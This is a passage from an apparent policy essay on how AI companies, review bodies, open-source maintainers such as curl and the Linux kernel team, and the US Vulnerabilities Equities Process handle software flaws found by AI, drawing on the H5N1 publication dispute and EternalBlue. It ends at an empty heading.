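That last idea suits AI findings, most of which are ordinary bugs. Otherwise, a conference is badly placed to control an exploit. It sees the work after the experiment is over, and authors at USENIX may disclose a vulnerability to the public while reviewers are still reading the paper. A company that never submits a paper avoids the process. *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, from the language-technology conference NAACL, similarly says that ethics review should happen when researchers design a study. For an AI search for flaws, an advance review can cover which software the AI may examine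 and what its operators will do with a grave result, but it can't cover a particular flaw that the search hasn't found yet.

### What biology did with H5N1

Biologists faced a closer equivalent in 2011, when they had a finished result that was dangerous to describe. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 seldom infected people, but about six in ten of those with confirmed infections had died. The teams had submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

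The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside scientists and security specialists, to review both papers. In December 2011 the panel advised the journals to publish the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Its advice was not binding, so the journals would make the final decision.

In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in this kind of experiment. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. The biosecurity panel met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. It now supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

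Several things had changed by the March meeting. The revised papers made clearer what the viruses could and could not do, including that the ferrets infected through the air in Fouchier's experiments had not died. The panel had also heard that knowing the mutations could help health agencies watch for dangerous strains in birds. Nobody had found a workable way to give the missing details only to the scientists who needed them. Michael Osterholm, a member who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the reversal. Whether or not he was right, a panel that reverses itself after hearing mainly from one side will attract that suspicion.

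Only the Dutch government stopped publication for a time, by requiring Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad. It granted the licence in April.

A software flaw differs from H5N1 because someone can usually fix it, which can make the details much less dangerous within weeks. A review body for software can therefore ask for a short delay until the flaw is fixed. The biosecurity panel had no such date to wait for, and neither would a body dealing with a weakness in the mathematics of encryption. In both cases, the body must still decide who gets the details withheld from the public and how they get them, which is the problem that made the first H5N1 recommendation fail.

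### Five groups with the same finding

A company's review body can restrain only that company, and someone else often has the same finding. Two laboratories altered H5N1, and OpenAI and Anthropic found their cryptographic weaknesses separately. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations where any one member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. In one example, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

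The group in this example can make the wrong decision even if every member is careful and unselfish. Each member estimates, with some error, how much good or harm publication would do. Since any one member can publish, the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is usually too optimistic. A larger group is more likely to make a wrong decision, even if its members are just as careful.

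Suppose five groups hold the same exploit, that publishing it would be a mistake, and that each group has a 10% chance of publishing it anyway. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or about 59%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41, or about 41%.

With twenty groups it would be 88%.

This calculation assumes that the groups decide independently. Real groups read the same papers and may even ask the same AI model for advice, which can make their decisions more alike. If all five always decided alike, the chance that at least one publishes would be only 10%. In a hypothetical case between these two, one exploit in five looks misleadingly harmless, and each group would publish such an exploit 42% of the time and any other exploit 2% of the time. Each group's average is still 10%, and the chance that at least one publishes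 is about 26%.

Rivalry can raise the 41% figure. A group that expects a competitor to publish may hurry to get the credit. If this raised each group's chance of letting the exploit out to 20%, the chance that at least one of the five would do so would be 67%, assuming they decide independently. The 41% is therefore only an illustration. It is more certain that five groups are more likely than one to let a dangerous exploit out, unless they always err together.

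Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that the members share their information before acting, or defer to a joint decision such as a vote. If the five groups in the example published only when at least three agreed, and their errors were independent, they would publish wrongly less than 1% of the time. When some exploits look misleadingly harmless, this rises to about 7%, because a vote offers little protection against a mistake that most voters share. This is a reason to choose members who are likely to make different mistakes.

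The curse would also apply if every group could veto publication, because the most pessimistic one would decide, and users might never get a warning they needed. It does not apply in the same way to private reports. If five finders tell the maintainers about the same bug, the main downside is that the maintainers have to read five emails.

### A design for exploit findings

The design below is a proposal based on these precedents and does not describe any company's practice. Security staff would handle ordinary bugs under the usual disclosure policy. A finding would go to the review body if nobody could fix it soon, if it could cause physical harm or affect a large part of the internet, or if the finder wanted to use the exploit or publish it early. If one in a hundred of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by November 2026 met any of these conditions, the body would have had about fifty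 cases.

| Feature | Proposed rule | Lesson behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Five voters, at least three from outside the company, including people who understand the exploit, how fixes reach users, and research ethics | Minnesota's board ruled without enough detail about the experiment |
| Conflicts of interest | No vote for the finder, the finder's managers, or anyone with recent ties to the affected vendor or its competitors | USENIX excludes conflicted reviewers from discussion as well as voting |
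| Time limit | A decision within 72 hours, after which the ordinary disclosure policy applies | The H5N1 review took months |
| Power to delay | A majority can postpone publication for two weeks at a time, but cannot postpone notice to the fixer | The H5N1 panel could only advise |
| Written record | The facts known at the time, the votes and the reasons for any dissent | USENIX has published its reviewers' ethical concerns about an accepted paper |
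| Emergency route | A duty officer isolates the finding and tells the fixer before the body meets | Minnesota's board heard of the experiment months after it ended |

The numbers in the table are judgements, and a company could reasonably choose others. The rule on conflicts needs the most adaptation. USENIX disqualifies anyone who has shared an employer with an author in the past two years, which would exclude every employee of the company that found the flaw. But a board with an outside majority can include two insiders if neither worked on the finding and neither's pay depends on how much publicity the model gets. The finder should explain the flaw, answer questions and then leave. USENIX also forbids authors from inventing conflicts to exclude a reviewer, which a company facing a sceptical outsider would be tempted to do.

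USENIX's handling of one accepted paper shows how to keep a useful record. In a statement issued with the paper, USENIX acknowledged the technical contribution but said that some of the experiments raised significant ethical concerns, and that every ethics committee member without a conflict of interest had been asked for an opinion. A body dealing with an exploit would have to keep its record secret until publication was safe, but it could post a hash of the record at once, as Anthropic does for its findings, so that nobody could later change the reasons undetected.

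In one hypothetical case, an AI system discovers on a Friday evening how to change the dose on a common brand of hospital drug pump. The duty officer stops the run, secures the transcript and telephones the manufacturer that night, without waiting for the review body. The body meets on Saturday to decide whether to warn hospitals before a fix exists, and how much they need to know to protect patients. If it learns on Monday that hospitals can disconnect the pumps from their networks without affecting treatment, the obvious next step would be to send a warning that recommends this but leaves out how the attack works.

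### Slow, ignorant or captive

A review body could be too slow. Setting up a study with a university board can take several months, as NAACL's chairs noted, while Anthropic's new policy aims to share details of serious flaws after only 30 days. The emergency route prevents the worst harm from delay because the repair starts before the body meets. But a body waiting for an absent member can still delay a warning to users, so the time limit has to expire without anyone's permission.

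A board's lack of expertise is harder to fix. According to IEEE S&P, university boards may never have encountered the problems of vulnerability disclosure. Hantke and colleagues describe remedies that researchers have proposed, such as review boards shared between institutions and a list of self-assessment questions on disclosure that existing boards could adopt. A shared board would review enough cases to become good at judging them. But few people can judge an attack on, say, a mobile phone's radio chip, and many of them work for a company with an interest in the answer. Showing the finding to more experts also increases the chance of a leak. For the rarest flaws, it may be better to let one specialist examine the evidence and explain it to voting members who never see the exploit.

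People may suspect that a company's ethics board will serve the company, and they have some reason to. In 2022 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for a Taser-carrying drone, although its ethics board had voted against even a trial. Most of the board resigned, and Axon paused the project the same week. The board's advice had not stopped the announcement, but the public resignations apparently had some effect. Board members who review secret exploits could not explain a resignation so freely. They would need stronger guarantees of independence, such as fixed terms, and the right to publish their dissent once a fix is in place.

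Even an independent review body sees only the cases that the company sends it. If the companies widened the remit of the accord's outside auditors, the auditors could take a random sample of the findings that never reached the body and check whether any should have. They would not need to re-examine the body's decisions, and in most cases they could wait until a flaw was fixed before looking at the finding.

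Any such system could also become a formality. Some of the 20 researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues warned that heavy regulation encourages mere compliance, with authors asking a language model to write their ethics sections. A company that must fill in a long form for each of several thousand bugs will automate the form. Sending the body only a few dozen cases a year gives its members time to debate each one.

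## Checking findings and reporting them to maintainers

Even with a review body for the most serious cases, someone has to confirm that each of thousands of ordinary bugs is real, judge how much it matters and explain it to the people who can fix it. AI has made it easy to claim that a program has a flaw, but people still do most of the work that follows, first at the finder's company and then again in the maintainer's project.

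### From a claim to a usable report

An AI search produces *candidates*, which Anthropic defines as distinct crashes or hypotheses about vulnerabilities that no one has checked yet. If the model reading Pantry's code writes that sorting might reveal private recipes, that hypothesis is a candidate, even if the model never tested it.

Someone then has to reproduce the flaw, in this case by installing the same version of Pantry on a clean machine, marking a recipe as private and sorting the list. Under the Linux kernel rules, a bug that nobody can reproduce is not exploitable and so is not a security bug. This is too strong, because a tester who fails may have the wrong settings, but it suits a team that can't investigate every suspected bug. AI has made this step easier. Daniel Stenberg founded and leads the development of curl, a free tool and code library for transferring data over the internet,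 with perhaps thirty billion installations. He writes in *"ignore the slop"* that proofs of concept used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and now take "just a prompt or two".

The finder also has to look for duplicates. Two crashes may have one cause, another researcher may have already reported the bug, or the developers may have fixed it in a newer version. Duplicates are hard to catch. Anthropic's count of reported findings fell between October and November 2026, mainly because the company discovered that many of them duplicated its other findings, so some maintainers had presumably read about the same bug twice. In June, Garrity noticed in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that several patches seemed to be older than Anthropic's reports of the flaws. In one case, another company, AISLE, had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL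 well before Anthropic reported it.

After that, a person reviews the finding. Anthropic pays outside security firms to reproduce a share of its findings, rate them and write the reports. OpenAI uses its own security engineers. An outside firm has less reason to judge the company's model favorably, but sharing findings with one creates another way for them to leak.

The report can be short. For Pantry, it might read: "On sites with the sorting menu switched on, Pantry 4.2 shows private recipes to any visitor who sorts the public list by cooking time. To reproduce this, mark a recipe as private, log out and sort the list. The fault is in the function that builds the sorted list. The attached patch fixes it and passes your tests. Until you release the patch, households can switch off the menu." This includes everything the kernel developers require (the exact version, the problem, the conditions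 and a way to reproduce it) and the extras they would like (the location, a tested fix and a stopgap for users). OpenAI sends much the same information and, where feasible, a ready-made test environment.

Stenberg complains that AI-written reports now run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves, regardless of how complex the bug is. The kernel developers ask for plain text with the main facts first and no invented consequences. They may also abandon a report if its sender cannot discuss it, so forwarding a model's output without understanding it may achieve nothing.

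Most reports then go through a private channel, such as a security email address or the private reporting feature of GitHub, where many projects keep their code. OpenAI prefers these two channels and generally follows the recipient's procedure. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a member of the security team replies to show that a human has seen the report. The team later accepts the claim or explains why it rejected it.

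### Why the two sides disagree about severity

The finder and the maintainer each rate the flaw's severity, usually as low, medium, high or critical. The rating affects which reports people read first and, under Anthropic's policy, how long the details stay secret. Many organisations derive it from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which uses the answers to a few standard questions to calculate a score from 0 to 10. The questions include whether the attack works over the internet, whether it needs an account or the victim's help, and how much the attacker could read, change or shut down.

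Anyone on the internet can exploit the Pantry flaw without an account or anyone else's help, but only to read data. Its CVSS 3.1 score is 5.3 (medium) if the loss of confidentiality is rated low, and 7.5 (high) if it is rated high. A finder who considers the recipes private data could easily rate that loss higher than a maintainer who doesn't.

The curl team has given up on CVSS and uses its own knowledge of the code to rate the severity of flaws. It cannot know how every customer uses curl, so it rates a flaw from curl's point of view and accepts that an affected user may see it differently (Stenberg, 2026, *a CVE dispute*). Maintainers usually know better than a finder which features people use. AI models try combinations of options that no real program is likely to contain and describe any resulting failure as a vulnerability.

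Both sides also have a stake in how severe a flaw is judged to be, since a more severe one brings the finder more credit and publicity and the maintainer more urgency and embarrassment. The curl team openly raised its threshold for a "low" vulnerability in 2026, partly because it was overloaded, and now treats the least plausible cases as plain bugs. It cannot dismiss everything minor, however, because the CVE programme has an appeals process through which someone else can assign a number to a real vulnerability if curl refuses to.

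Anthropic's ledger can show three severity ratings for the same flaw, from its model Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer. Claude's ratings were higher than those of human reviewers, and Garrity objected that outsiders could not see why Claude's were higher because Anthropic did not publish the CVSS answers behind any of the ratings. When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating unless it has credible evidence of attacks. This default is reasonable, but it lets an overloaded maintainer gain time by choosing a lower rating.

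### Anthropic's numbers

Anthropic is unusual in publishing counts for each stage. OpenAI's policy contains none, so nobody can compare the two companies' error rates. The latest figures on Anthropic's dashboard are those for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 | |
| Candidates that outside firms reviewed | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
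| Findings that the firms confirmed | 6,009 | 94.2% of those they reviewed |
| Reports sent after a firm's review | 1,862 | 36.6% of all reports |
| Reports that Anthropic sent directly | 3,225 | 63.4% of all reports |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 | 71.5% of all reports |
| Flaws with a known patch | 629 | 12.4% of all reports |

The 94.2% applies only to findings that the firms examined. Anthropic prioritizes those that look critical or high in severity, so the other 31,590 candidates may contain more mistakes. The reports it sent directly may also include false positives. The firms count a bug as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for instance because the faulty code seldom runs.

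Three days after these counts, curl received a batch of reports that suggests how much the definition matters. The project had joined OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans open-source code for flaws, and on 5 November an automated email listed 45 vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers agreed that 41 of them (91%) were real problems, but accepted only five (11%) as vulnerabilities, all rated low. They classed the other 36 as "just bugs" and three more reports as not even bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the flaw it warned of. The batch shows that a model can find real bugs and still misjudge whether most of them are security threats. But one batch from one unusually well-tested project can't give an error rate for other projects, and curl had just raised its threshold.

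Such scans can also find serious flaws. An Anthropic researcher had earlier used the same scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, which could let a malicious server run code on a computer uploading a file to it. The curl team rated its severity high rather than critical because an attack would need several unlikely conditions and would most probably just crash the program.

The 12.4% is the easiest figure to misread. If a finder sends a project 100 reports in March and 700 at the end of October, and the project fixes all of the first batch by June, only 12.5% of the flaws have patches in early November, even though no fix so far has taken more than about three months. Measuring how fast maintainers work would require following the reports from a single month and counting how many had patches after 30, 60 and 90 days, which the published totals don't allow.

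The figure also doesn't mean that 88% of the reports describe open holes, because some reports are wrong, some describe bugs that the maintainers have decided to leave alone, and Anthropic may not know of every fix. On the other hand, a patch counts as soon as the maintainers release it, even if few users have installed it.

In June, Garrity examined counts of 23,019 candidates and 1,596 reports. By November the models had added 14,947 candidates, while the number of reports had risen by 3,491, fewer than one for every four new candidates. Removing duplicates made the increase in reports look somewhat smaller than it was. At that pace of reporting, Anthropic would need about four years to report the remaining candidates, if all of them deserved a report. Garrity's similar estimate in June was 2.4 years, so the backlog has been growing faster than people can clear it.

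### When one flaw affects many products

All these counts cover only one finder reporting to one project. But curl's code is also inside phones, cars and game consoles, and a repair to curl protects their owners only after each manufacturer has passed it on. The problem is worse if ten unrelated programs contain the same mistake, or if the fault lies in a protocol that all ten follow. Each team then has to write its own patch, and the first patch published reveals the flaw to attackers before the other nine programs are fixed.

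The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 showed how unevenly news of a vulnerability can spread. Google privately told the developers of OpenSSL about it, and a Finnish company, Codenomicon, found it independently. The web services company Cloudflare heard early enough to protect its servers before the public announcement on 7 April. Yahoo and many others learned of it at the same time as attackers.

Two international standards set out what a vendor should do. ISO/IEC 29147 covers its dealings with outsiders, such as receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the internal work of investigating a report and producing a fix. Both suit a company with staff and procedures better than they suit Pantry's volunteers. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, has written guidelines for cases with several vendors. It advises the parties to build working relationships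 in advance, keep one another informed, use a coordinator where one would help and be ready to respond quickly if the details come out early. CERT/CC runs VINCE, a web platform where the finder and all the affected vendors can discuss a case together.

Groups that work closely together can have incompatible disclosure rules. The Linux kernel's security team fixes a flaw first and then allows a short embargo, normally of no more than seven days, for testing and large installations. The makers of Linux distributions, the packaged versions that people install, share a private mailing list called linux-distros, where the embargo starts with the first message and can last at most 14 days. If a finder wrote to both on the same day and the fix took three weeks, the linux-distros embargo would expire a week before the fix was ready. The kernel team therefore tells finders not to contact linux-distros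 until the maintainers have accepted a fix.

Coordinators can also help when a maintainer doesn't answer. For reports from 1 January 2027 onwards, Anthropic plans to take a finding to an outside coordinator if the maintainer hasn't responded within 15 days. OpenAI has set no such period, but may share details with coordinators and government agencies without the vendor's consent. In November, maintainers had not acknowledged 1,452 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports, or 29%. Some of those reports were probably less than 15 days old, and the new rule won't apply to any of them. But if maintainers leave a similar share of future reports unacknowledged, Anthropic alone could send a coordinator hundreds of cases a year, many of them minor bugs.

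### The strain on maintainers

A maintainer who responds to a report has several jobs to do. For each credible report, Stenberg verifies the claim, judges its importance, writes a patch, works out when the bug first appeared, drafts a public advisory, and corresponds with the finder and his own team.

At first, AI mostly added invented and worthless reports, which led curl to close its bug bounty, a scheme that paid for valid findings, on 1 February 2026. From March the reports became good, but they were harder to deal with. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) put the share of reports that proved to be real vulnerabilities at 15–16%, at least as high as before AI, while the number of reports had doubled in a year. Developers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

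Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* that curl received 18 reports within 24 hours on 14 May, a public holiday, as many as it used to get in two months. By the end of that month it was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), he called the volume of reports a health concern and mentioned that his wife had worried about his working hours for the first time. The project had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, although every flaw it had confirmed since late 2023 had been of low or medium severity.

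Stenberg's team then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for curl for all of July, as he announced in *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026). One person emailed him a report anyway, and he ignored it. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the month as a relief with virtually no downsides for the people involved, though Stenberg could not yet rule out that attackers had benefited. The team had expected a surge of reports when it reopened on 3 August, but only seven arrived in the first week, and one of them was a real vulnerability of low severity (*[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026)). That is about the rate before the break, so most people had apparently not saved up their July findings. They may have dropped them or turned to other software. The other security teams on which Stenberg serves had no such lull.

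Reports to the Linux kernel's security list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day within about two years, according to TechSpot (2026). Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) reports that the number of CVEs fixed in each kernel release rose from around 500 to nearly 2,000, although most of the additional ones were lower priority and often in old or obscure code.

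Widely used vulnerability databases have to process these entries. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, more than twice the total for 2025, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*. AI did not start this problem, since the US National Vulnerability Database, whose analysts add severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries, already had a large backlog in 2024.

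Some evidence suggests that volunteer maintainers are still coping. The same article quotes Natalie Silvanovich, an engineer at Google's Project Zero, who said that volunteer projects had fixed every bug her team reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except for one that took 31. But Project Zero is known for careful research on serious flaws, and maintainers may well put its reports first. If so, its experience is a good guide to how fast volunteers can fix an urgent bug, but not to how they handle other reports. These quick fixes are also compatible with the warning from another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, that maintainers will eventually burn out and give up.

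### Moving bugs into the open

Two projects have responded by partly giving up private reporting. One, the Linux kernel, adopted Linus Torvalds's proposal to treat bugs found by AI as public. In a message of 6 May 2026, which the kernel developer Willy Tarreau quoted in his reply, Torvalds argued that secrecy makes a bug harder to deal with, and that the only excuse for a private list is that outsiders don't know about the bug. He excluded bugs that took special hardware or a state's resources to find.

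Tarreau, who was drafting the kernel's new rules, thought it "only 99.9% true" that the other bugs were no secret. He had used such tools himself and knew that skill and luck affected what they found, so a determined researcher might find a bug that nobody else had. He wanted an exception for these cases but could not think how to word it, since most reporters wrongly believed they had done something exceptional. The team had recently received up to three reports of the same bug within two days. The final text includes no exception, although it allows that a finder may have good reasons to think a bug is still secret.

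On 17 May, Torvalds called the private list "almost entirely unmanageable". In the post reproduced in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but they're making the security* (2026), he added that private handling makes duplication worse because reporters cannot see one another's reports. This is probably his best practical argument, since it holds even if no attacker has found the bug.

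Since 26 October, the curl project has asked finders to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly, however they found them, and has kept only high and critical ones private. It hopes outsiders will help assess reports and check the fixes. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit flaws against curl's users, but accepts it because these flaws are not terrible.

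The curl rule seems better for most projects because it depends on how much harm a flaw could do. It keeps a serious flaw private even if an AI system found it, whereas the kernel's rule would keep only the reproducer private. The curl rule's weakness is that the finder has to judge the severity before choosing a channel. Stenberg says researchers almost never understate a problem, and AI models tend to exaggerate, so most mistakes would probably send a harmless bug to the private channel. A finder who is unsure can start there and let the team decide.

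### Pacing, patches and money

Anthropic promises not to send a large number of findings to one project without first trying to agree on a pace, except for flaws that attackers are already using. Its reports are unevenly spread across the 680 projects it has contacted, which have received an average of seven or eight each. Thirteen of the CVE records that it had made public by November concerned a single encryption library, wolfSSL. The curl team, which had asked for its scan, received all 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg entered the 45 reports into the project's tracker himself, over several days, to soften the impact on his colleagues.

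Pacing also leaves the finder with a backlog of unreported flaws. If Pantry's volunteers can handle five reports a week and receive seven, they fall behind by about a hundred a year. If the finder sends only five, the volunteers can keep up, but the other two accumulate each week in the finder's own files. Somebody may steal them, and other people may discover the same flaws. Pacing therefore makes most sense when the finder sends the worst flaws first and holds back only those that can wait.

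A finder can also do more of the repair. The kernel developers ask people who find bugs with AI to have it write a fix and to test that fix before reporting, because many of these tools are better at writing code than at evaluating it. Anthropic includes a candidate patch where it can and labels its origin. In the curl batch, a few patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the fix. Eleven of the 41 real problems were still open when Stenberg described the exercise. The maintainer still has to review even a perfect patch, check that it breaks nothing and, for a vulnerability, write the advisory. Once a fix is public, other researchers run their own models on it to look for similar mistakes nearby, which can lead to more reports.

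More paid maintainers would help with all of this. Stenberg has asked the companies that build curl into their products to buy support contracts so that the project can pay more developers, but he doesn't expect much to change. Paying customers kept their support during the July break, which gave worried companies a reason to sign up, but none did. Stenberg half-jokingly envies projects that got funding because they had shipped a disastrous bug. Large technology companies, for example, began paying for OpenSSL's maintenance only after Heartbleed.

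The companies that run the searches have at least as strong a reason to pay. If each of the several dozen findings from Anthropic's OpenBSD search took a maintainer one working day to check, fix and document, the search would have created several weeks of work for people Anthropic does not employ. A company that budgeted for this work as well as the computing would have a better idea of what a finding costs and more reason to leave out the trivial ones.

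## Governments as recipients of dangerous findings

A national government can warn thousands of operators on the same day, including those that run power stations and military networks. Its specialists can test a flaw on classified equipment. It can also order some organizations to act. For example, the US cybersecurity agency CISA can require civilian federal agencies to install a patch by a set date, although it has no such general power over private companies.

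*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber office jointly warned about the cryptographic weaknesses that AI companies had privately reported, while the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to replace their encryption sooner. Eight large technology companies backed the call the same day. A blog post by one AI company would hardly have drawn such a response. But the joint statement also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the seemingly mixed messages left even security experts unsure how serious the problem was.

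A government may also have a reason to leave a flaw unrepaired. The NSA protects American military networks and also breaks into foreign ones. A flaw in a popular phone endangers American officials who carry it, but it also lets the agency listen to foreigners with the same model. Telling the manufacturer protects the officials but ends the spying.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The United States settles this conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the agencies' competing interests. The process dates from the Obama administration, but the government did not publish its charter until 15 November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) linked the release to growing concern that agencies were hoarding exploits and had lost control of some of them.

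Under the charter, ten departments and agencies sit on an Equities Review Board: the Departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House budget office. The Defense Department's delegation includes the NSA, which runs the board's secretariat. A National Security Council official directs the process.

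An agency that learns of a flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The secretariat tells the other members within one business day, and any member with an interest has five business days to agree or object. If the members can't settle an objection among themselves, the board decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. An outvoted member can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board chooses disclosure, the vendor should be told within seven business days if possible. The board must review each flaw it keeps secret every year.

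The board weighs four groups of considerations:

- *Defence.* How many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely adversaries are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch.
- *Intelligence, law enforcement and operations.* How useful the flaw is against real targets, and whether the agency has another way to get the same information.
- *Commerce.* What would happen to the government's relations with companies if they learned that it had known.
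- *International relations.* The same question about other countries.

Under the charter, the government discloses a flaw by default, unless it has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes. The board can also choose a middle option, such as telling users how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, or warning allied governments in secret.

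The exceptions are broad. Agreements with foreign or private partners can limit what the government may disclose, and some sensitive operations stay outside the normal review. A classified annex sets out the details. In 2016 the FBI paid for a tool to unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers, then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details. An agency can therefore avoid the review by paying to use an exploit without learning how it works.

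Outsiders can't tell how consistently the US government follows its default of disclosing flaws. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its own review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. The first public figures for the whole government, for 2023, listed 39 disclosed flaws, ten of which agencies had held back in earlier years. Those figures left out the number of flaws still secret, so they can't be used to calculate a disclosure rate.

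### EternalBlue

The best-known flaw that the NSA kept secret is the one behind EternalBlue, the Windows exploit that the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. The Washington Post reported that year, citing former officials, that the agency had used the exploit for more than five years. Some of the officials had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, but the agency told the company only after learning that the exploit had been stolen. Whether the flaw went through the equities process is not public.

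In May the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, although Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. In June the NotPetya malware, which used EternalBlue along with other methods, spread from Ukraine to companies such as the shipping line Maersk. The White House later estimated NotPetya's total damage at more than $10 billion.

Critics of the NSA have a good but incomplete case when they treat this as proof that it should have reported the flaw at once. The victims had not installed an available patch, and some would probably have been just as slow in 2012. But with five more years, many of them could have replaced their old computers, and a criminal who wanted the exploit would have had to write it. Nobody outside the government can weigh the benefit of earlier disclosure against the intelligence the tool collected, which officials described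 to the Post as extraordinary.

The leak also harmed people who had no say in the decision. British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments because of an exploit that an American agency had built for its own purposes. Dark Reading's *White House releases new charter for using disclosing security vulnerabilities* (2017) presents the charter as a response to the demands for openness that followed the Shadow Brokers leak, but publishing a procedure doesn't make stored exploits harder to steal.

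AI weakens one of the main arguments for keeping a flaw secret. American officials have long asked whether "nobody but us" could find or use it, and a flaw that took years of expert work might pass that test. If an AI company found the flaw with its own model, the test fails because the company already knows about it, and other people may soon have a model that can find it too.

### Reports from a private laboratory

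An AI company that reports a flaw to the US government may therefore wonder whether an intelligence agency will exploit it. The charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known, which seems to cover a private tip. But the charter counts a flaw as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it. If the company has already told the vendor, the process does not apply and agencies have no decision to make about disclosure, though they may still be able to use the flaw until the patch is widely installed.

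It also matters which agency receives the report. CISA accepts reports for coordinated disclosure, which aims to get the flaw to the people who can repair it. A report made only to the NSA carries no such expectation, and if the flaw is unpatched, it seems to be the kind of case the equities board exists to decide.

The charter of the equities process appears to apply most clearly when the government itself uses AI to find a flaw that no vendor knows about. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a clearinghouse that discovers flaws as well as receiving them. The full text of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention the equities process or promise that agencies will use such flaws only for defence.

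The process could not review AI-discovered flaws one by one. Even at five minutes each, the board would need about 424 hours, or more than ten working weeks, to review the 5,087 flaws Anthropic reported, but the charter expects it to meet monthly. Agencies with their own AI searches would have to settle most cases by a general rule, and the easiest rule to defend would be to automatically disclose anything a commercially available model can find.

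A weakness in the mathematics of cryptography fits the charter poorly, because there is no single vendor whose awareness would make it count as public. It is not publicly known whether the equities board has considered the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported. Before handing over the details, a company reporting such a weakness could ask agencies to commit in writing to using them only to protect systems, but it would have little means of checking that they complied.

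### From capabilities to flaws

Before AI companies had thousands of flaws to report, researchers were more concerned about reporting what a model could do. A model's ability to find serious flaws in any browser is a capability, while a specific browser flaw that shows one user's passwords to another is a finding. A government that learns of the capability early can prepare for many findings, but a maintainer needs a specific finding to write a patch.

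In 2024 a group of researchers proposed a scheme called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities with both harmful and useful applications. They modeled it on vulnerability disclosure. A *finder*, such as an AI developer or an outside tester, would send evidence to a central coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would judge which reports mattered and pass them to *defenders*, the agencies and companies able to prepare for the danger. Reports could be voluntary or compulsory. Reporting to the coordinator was meant as a minimum, so companies could still warn one another directly.

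The proposal took its definition of a dangerous model from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the compulsory federal reports, but voluntary testing agreements between the government and some laboratories continued. California then passed a law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An ordinary flaw found during a test would not normally have to be reported.

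Executive Order 14409 recreated parts of the 2024 proposal as two voluntary arrangements. One is a clearinghouse for flaws. Under the other, the NSA tests models in secret to decide whether their hacking abilities put them in a special category. The 2024 proposal would have sent evidence about a capability to the people who had to prepare for it. Under the order, officials share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but a hospital or a browser maker has no right to see them.

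### Gold Eagle

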